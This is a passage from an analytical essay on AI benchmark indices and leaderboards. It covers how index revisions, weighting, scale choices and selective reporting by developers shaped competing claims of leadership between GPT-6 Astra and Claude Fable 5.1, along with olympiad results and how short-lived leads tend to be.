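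Version 4.1.1 of the index had nine tests, and two of them, GDPval-AA and the customer-service test τ³-Banking, made up 34% of the score. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 the day after Astra came out and cut their combined weight to 15%. That probably helped Astra, because Fable 5.1 had set the record on GDPval-AA and Astra did worse on it than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new version also removed GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, and added GDP.pdf and AA-Briefcase. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 7 points on GDP.pdf, which has a weight of 10%, so the result moved Astra 0.7 index points relative to Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 led on AA-Briefcase and stayed first overall.

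Version 4.3 replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, where Astra had the highest score of any model. It also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% on the old version, which left other models little room to beat it. On the new one, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, which gave Astra another 0.7 points. Version 5.0 then removed GDPval-AA and SciCode, a test of scientific programming on which Fable 5.1 had been stronger. It gave 40% of the weight to three tests it added.

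Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol changed just as quickly. Both scored 61 when Astra launched on September 3. Astra led by 4 points on version 4.2 the next day and by 6 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

Some of this movement comes from Artificial Analysis's revisions to graders and rating scales, not from its choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders and one test for version 4.1.1, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

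Artificial Analysis had good reasons to change the index. The company says it had delayed updates to keep the index stable through recent launches, but that frontier models were improving too fast to wait for version 5. It replaced saturated tests and added private ones, and the share of the index that uses private items or withheld answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. A reader could reasonably trust the newer ranking more because of these changes. But the older tests also measured real skills, so the reversal doesn't show that Fable 5.1's earlier lead was a mistake.

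### Benchmarks as voters

Voting theory deals with a similar problem. Each benchmark can be seen as a voter who ranks the models, and the index as the rule that combines the votes. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule that works for every possible set of rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter ranks A above B, the result ranks A above B.
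- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how voters order A and B, whatever they think of C.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Ranking models by their average position breaks the second condition. Suppose A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two. A's average position is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then model C is added, which comes last on the three tests A won and falls between B and A on the other two. A's average position becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so adding C, which finishes last overall, moves B into first place.

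A weighted average of scores avoids this, because adding C doesn't change the scores of A or B. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, and an average also uses the size of each gap. But comparing gaps across tests means treating 10 points in mathematics as equal to 10 points in coding, and the harder coding test in the first example showed how much this assumption can affect the result. A test's designers can change the gaps by adding easy or hard items.

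Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this comparison to real benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They measured how much the order of the models varied between a benchmark's tasks, and how far the overall ranking could move after changes that shouldn't matter, such as adding weaker models when the benchmark combines rankings, or rescaling a task without changing the order of the models on it when the benchmark averages scores. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, and found that overall rankings were less stable in benchmarks where the order varied more between tasks.

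An index built from similar tests will be stable, but it adds little to what any one of them shows. If the tests are very different, the index covers more of what people want to know, but its ranking depends more on how its designers combined the scores.

For a weighted average, it is easy to check how much a new test could change. Suppose a model leads by $G$ points, a new test takes a share $v$ of the weight, and the other weights shrink in proportion. If the model leads by $g$ points on the new test, its overall lead becomes

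$$(1-v)G + vg$$

If a new test makes up 10% of an index, a model that leads by 5 points loses first place only if it scores more than 45 points below the runner-up on that test. A 1-point lead disappears with a 9-point deficit. If new tests make up 40% of the index, an average deficit of 7.5 points on them erases even a 5-point lead. Removing a test can also reverse the order of two models with close scores.

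Adding a model can also change other models' scores if part of the index compares models with each other. AA-Briefcase's rating does, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's contribution when it adds the model to the index. Epoch refits all its curves together, so its scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results, and two models with nearly equal scores could swap places because of data about other models.

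### What one index point means

Index points look like units of ability, but equal gaps may not be equal steps. On the current Intelligence Index, a model can gain one point in any of these ways:

- a 133-point higher rating on AA-Briefcase
- a pass rate 10 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, or between 6 and 7 more of its 66 tasks
- a hallucination rate 20 points lower on AA-Omniscience

These achievements count the same because of the weights and conversions that Artificial Analysis chose, not because they are equally difficult or useful. Points also change meaning between versions of the index. Fable 5.1's score fell from 66 to 53 in about a week because the tests got harder.

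Even on a single test, the size of a gap depends on the scale used to measure it. In the first example, A leads B by 10 points in mathematics (90% to 80%) and trails by 12 in coding (60% to 72%), so B wins the plain average. But A makes half as many errors as B in mathematics, while B makes only 30% fewer errors than A in coding. A common way to give more weight to gains near 100% is to convert each score $s$ to its log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$. On that scale, A leads by 0.81 in mathematics and B leads by 0.54 in coding, so A wins with equal weights.

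Epoch describes its scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equivalence depends on the curve Epoch chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

A change of variables shows why the data can't settle this. Let $x = e^{C}$ and $d = e^{D}$. The same curve then becomes

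$$\sigma(\alpha(C-D)) = \frac{x^{\alpha}}{x^{\alpha}+d^{\alpha}}$$

Both versions predict the same scores and rank the models in the same order. But capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second, so two equal steps become unequal, with the later step about 2.7 times as large as the earlier one.

Comparing the index with an outside measure can make its points easier to interpret. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks would therefore add about as many points as going from eight hours to sixteen. Those steps are equal when measured as ratios, but not when measured in hours added.

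## Whether narrow wins establish an overall lead

Developers often present a win on one or a few tests as evidence that their model is ahead overall. Whether that follows depends on what "ahead" means, how the model won, and whether its rivals could have done the same.

### Three meanings of an overall lead

*Dominance* means that model A is at least as good as model B on every task and better on at least one. A dominant model has the higher weighted average whatever the weights. To show dominance, an evaluator needs scores for both models on a wide range of tasks under comparable conditions. One clear loss refutes dominance, but a narrow loss doesn't, because even a dominant model can lose some tests by chance. If A is truly better on 30 tests and has a 95% chance of winning each one, it wins all 30 only about 21% of the time ($0.95^{30}$).

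Model A has a *weighted lead* over model B if its total score is higher under a chosen set of task weights. A can still lose many of the individual tasks. Establishing a weighted lead requires a gap larger than the margin of error, on tests that cover the tasks in question, and an order that holds under reasonable changes to the weights. The order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did not hold when the Intelligence Index changed in September and October.

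The last meaning is a *lead for a purpose*, where A is better at the tasks that a user or policymaker cares about. A narrow win may be enough to show this kind of lead if the test resembles those tasks. On GDP.xlsx, a test of work inside spreadsheets, Surge AI lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 38.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 22.9%. Argon was at least 7 points behind both on the Intelligence Index in October, but a financial analyst would have good reason to try it first. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Neon ranked first in biology and sixth overall. They think it won in biology because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more biology tasks. Fewer refusals are an advantage for a biologist, but they are little evidence of how much biology each model knows.

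A policymaker worried about cyberattacks may care about the most capable attacker and hardly at all about an average over many subjects. Epoch AI has a separate cyber index for such questions. It includes tests that the general index lacks, and a model can get a cyber score even if it has too few results for a general one.

An index's name isn't enough to show that the index fits a purpose. Artificial Analysis publishes indices for several industries. Its legal index includes all five tests from its economics index and adds one on long documents and one on office workflows. A law firm would still want to know how a model handles its own kind of cases.

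### From one win to a general lead

The usual argument runs like this:

1. Model A won at X.
2. Doing X requires general ability.
3. So A is ahead generally.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. They show that A has a good deal of general ability, but B may have more. The argument also needs the premise that B would have done worse at X with similar effort.

The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for high school students with a maximum score of 42, is a good test of this argument. In July, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before, according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*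 (Chen, 2026). But neither Chinese company led the general rankings. Earlier that month, The Aggregate Digest (2026) had listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the new leader of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The scores are not in much doubt. China.com's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题* (2026) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, congratulating Huawei on its 42 points. Calling them wins over other labs is more questionable, because the two companies were just the first to announce results, and a perfect score can only tie with another perfect score.

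It is also unclear how much general ability the contest requires of an AI system. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌* (Zhong, 2026) reports that Huawei entered an agent built for competitions, not a general model. The agent translated problems into formal statements, checked intermediate results, backtracked when they failed, and could use software for algebra and geometry. Its score does not show how well Huawei's general models write contracts or fix bugs.

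Nvidia published more detail about its entry in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a Nemotron model the company trained for olympiad mathematics. The official graders gave the model 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The model used about 707 million tokens and 1,464 GPU-hours to find the six proofs.

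The coding-agent company Cline got the same score from a cheap general model. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points on the 2026 problems for 12 cents. The proofs were graded blind, but not by the IMO's official graders, and a single run could have been lucky. Still, if a gold-level score can come from either route, the score alone is weak evidence about the model that produced it.

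The scaffold can also determine whether a model reaches gold. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) tested several models on the 2026 problems, both in their providers' own coding agents and in a scaffold called AutoFyn. AutoFyn works in rounds, each with a fresh context, and searches for counterexamples to its own proofs. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. The team was testing its own scaffold, though it used audited grades.

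The same study undermines the missing premise that rivals would have done worse. Claude Fable 5 scored a perfect 42 in both agents. Anthropic released it in June, before the contest, so the model can't have learned the problems in training. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) later solved formal versions of all six problems with an open-source workflow. The perfect scores in July therefore show that Huawei and Xiaohongshu can build excellent olympiad systems, but not that they were ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI, even at olympiad mathematics.

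At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, Nvidia's Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points, and the best human scored 498.3. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that the live entry used adaptations for that contest. A more general procedure averaged 521.7 over five runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls within that range, so the adaptations may have made no difference. In both cases, though, Nvidia had trained the underlying model for competitive programming. Although Ultra-CC beat every human at this contest, Nvidia had no model in the top five of the Intelligence Index, a broader ranking, in October. Anthropic and OpenAI held all five places.

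How far a win should change a reader's mind depends on how likely it was if the model were *not* ahead. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{win} \mid \text{ahead})}{P(\text{win} \mid \text{not ahead})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks a model has a 20% chance of being ahead overall. If a model that is ahead would win a narrow benchmark 90% of the time, and one that is not ahead would win it 20% of the time, a win raises the reader's estimate to 53%. If special training lets models that are not ahead win 70% of the time, the same win raises the estimate only from 20% to 24%.

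### Ahead in mathematics and behind in software

A model can also lead a broad index while trailing in an important field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI also calculates indices for single fields, each using only that field's benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 with 167.

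The field scores use the same scale as the general index. Astra's score of 170 in mathematics means it does as well on the mathematics tests as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170. The scale compares models with each other, not with people, so the score doesn't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at software in any absolute sense.

On these estimates, neither model dominates the other. Astra leads by a weighted 2 points on Epoch's selection of tests, but a software company would have some reason to prefer Fable 5.1. Both gaps are small. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals roughly 3 to 5 points wide for four models that held the ECI record between September 2024 and April 2025. A field score uses fewer tests than the general score, so its error is probably larger.

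The software result is more believable because it fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) compares each Claude model's field scores with its own general score. Most generations scored above their general score in software and below it in mathematics. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

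That comparison is within each model, so a Claude model could be relatively weak in mathematics and still beat most rivals at it if its general score was high enough. Epoch also included models with as few as two benchmarks in each field, so some individual estimates are rough, and the pattern across generations is better evidence than any one of them.

### When a win is strong evidence

Some wins show an ability that no test score had established. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included two new results about gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over ten years that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 246 or less. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this number to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. The second result improved a bound on unusually large gaps by changing a term that had stayed the same for over 80 years.

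New theorems are much stronger evidence than another point on a mathematics benchmark. The model couldn't have memorized the answers, and there was no maximum score at which several models could tie. Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but those problems have known solutions. Proving a new theorem requires finding an approach without knowing whether one exists and noticing when a long argument goes wrong, and these skills are plausibly useful in many other fields.

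New models also tend to improve on many tests at once. In a single issue in July, The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the new leader on at least eight boards, including a biology test (by 14 points), a puzzle game (by 11), research-level physics and professional documents. We would expect this if a general factor accounts for much of the variation between models. Someone who knew only Sol's biology result would have been right to expect it to do well in physics.

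The list is a little less impressive than it looks, because a digest of new leaders leaves out every board where Sol didn't take the lead. Four of the eight margins were under 2 points, and one of the boards was the ECI, which combines other tests.

A model that makes a breakthrough in one area can also get worse in another. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. Artificial Analysis noted that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Astra may have stopped working too soon, which would not necessarily affect its work in mathematics.

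The prime number results show that Astra, with whatever help it had, could contribute to research mathematics. They also make it likely that Astra improved on earlier models in ways that extend beyond those two problems. They are weaker evidence that it was ahead of Fable 5.1 even in mathematics, because they don't show how Fable 5.1 would have done on the same problems. Fable 5.1's record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index is more direct evidence of that. For software, the index is better evidence than the theorems, and it puts Fable 5.1 ahead. Readers also can't work out a success rate from a few successes without knowing how many problems the model tried.

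### Which results developers choose to report

Developers choose which benchmarks to put in a launch announcement, and they rarely choose the same ones. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

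Even the most common benchmark, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two releases would both report it about 22% of the time ($0.468^2$). For the tenth most common benchmark, which appeared in 24.5% of releases, the figure would be only 6%.

Companies also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but companies presented it as one in only 53.7% of the releases that used it. In others, they called it a test of reasoning or of agents, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compared two companies' "reasoning" scores might be comparing a coding test with a science test.

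Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had helped create and then used to evaluate its own model. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. A lab may need a test for an ability that nobody else has measured yet, so this isn't necessarily a sign of bias. But the lab also knows the test unusually well and decides whether to publish the result.

The study covers only announcements, not the longer technical documents, where developers often give more results. A benchmark that only one developer uses can still compare several companies' models if that developer tests its rivals' models too. Comparison is therefore still possible despite the fragmentation, but developers choose which results to include in their launch-day tables and have a stake in how their models compare.

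Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose two models are equally good, and each wins 20 of 40 tests. If one developer publishes only 14 of its model's wins and two of its losses, the model appears to have a large lead. A random selection of 16 tests would include 14 or more wins only about 0.01% of the time.

### OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The announcement's table had 34 rows of capability results. Fable 5.1, the strongest rival on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, had a score in only 16 of them. Astra beat it in 14 of those, all but Humanity's Last Exam with tools and the Intelligence Index.

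The table can't establish dominance, because it shows two losses and has 18 rows without a comparison. Eight rows list only OpenAI's own models, and five come from its internal tests. Fourteen wins out of 16 is still a strong record, and there is no evidence that OpenAI hid a long list of losses. Fable 5.1 had come out only days earlier, which may explain many of the missing comparisons.

The claim to be the most intelligent model sounds like it refers to a weighted total. The table's one broad index from an outside firm is the Intelligence Index. On the version current that day, Astra scored 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 with 65.7, Claude Opus 5 with 63.1 and Claude Fable 5 with 62.1. Fable 5.1 stayed ahead of Astra until September 9, when they tied. On Epoch's index, Astra led by 2 points. The outside evidence from around the launch therefore supports placing Astra among the best few public models,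 but not a clear overall lead.

OpenAI also called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Its own coding results are more mixed:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | Claude Fable 5, 64.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% |
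| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8% |
| Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | Claude Opus 5, 68.1 |

Astra came first in three of the six rows, one of which was an internal test. Several of the gaps are too small to count for or against it. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions about writing clean code that maintainers could merge. OpenAI took these from a similar message in Codex and says it didn't optimize them for the test.

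Outside results were also mixed. Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 62 on the next version of its Coding Agent Index. On DeepSWE, it scored Astra 4 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI had reported Astra 1.4 points above it. Epoch put Fable 5.1 ahead in software by 3 points, although Astra beat Fable 5.1 in all five coding rows where OpenAI had scores for both. Epoch's and OpenAI's findings can both be right about their own tests. It would have been easy to defend calling Astra "one of the best models for software engineering."

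### Unreleased models and short leads

Public leaderboards are weaker evidence about which company is ahead than about which model is, because they mostly cover models that outsiders can use. On September 2, Anthropic ranked first on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI already had Astra but had delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen safeguards, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of Fable 5.1, only to selected US organizations.

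The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how much a delay can matter. By Epoch AI's estimate, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is worth

$$\frac{2}{14} \times 52 \approx 7 \text{ weeks}$$

A company that spends two months testing safeguards before a release could therefore look more than 2 points weaker than it is. Outsiders can't correct for this, because they don't know how long each company holds its models back or how good the unreleased ones are. A leaderboard can support the claim that a company has the best public model on certain tests at a certain date. It is much weaker evidence about which company has the best model, including unreleased ones, which may be what a government most wants to know.

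Leads among public models often don't last long. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set an ECI record at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3, released 16 days later, passed it. When SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on November 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 12%. By November 26, Kan and colleagues had reported scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came within 3 points of Astra's top ARC-AGI-3 score in about six weeks, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

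A short lead can still be valuable to someone with a hard problem to solve this month. A company signing a one-year contract has less reason to care who is first on the day it signs. It would do better to ask which developers have stayed near the front on tasks like its own, and how much switching would cost.
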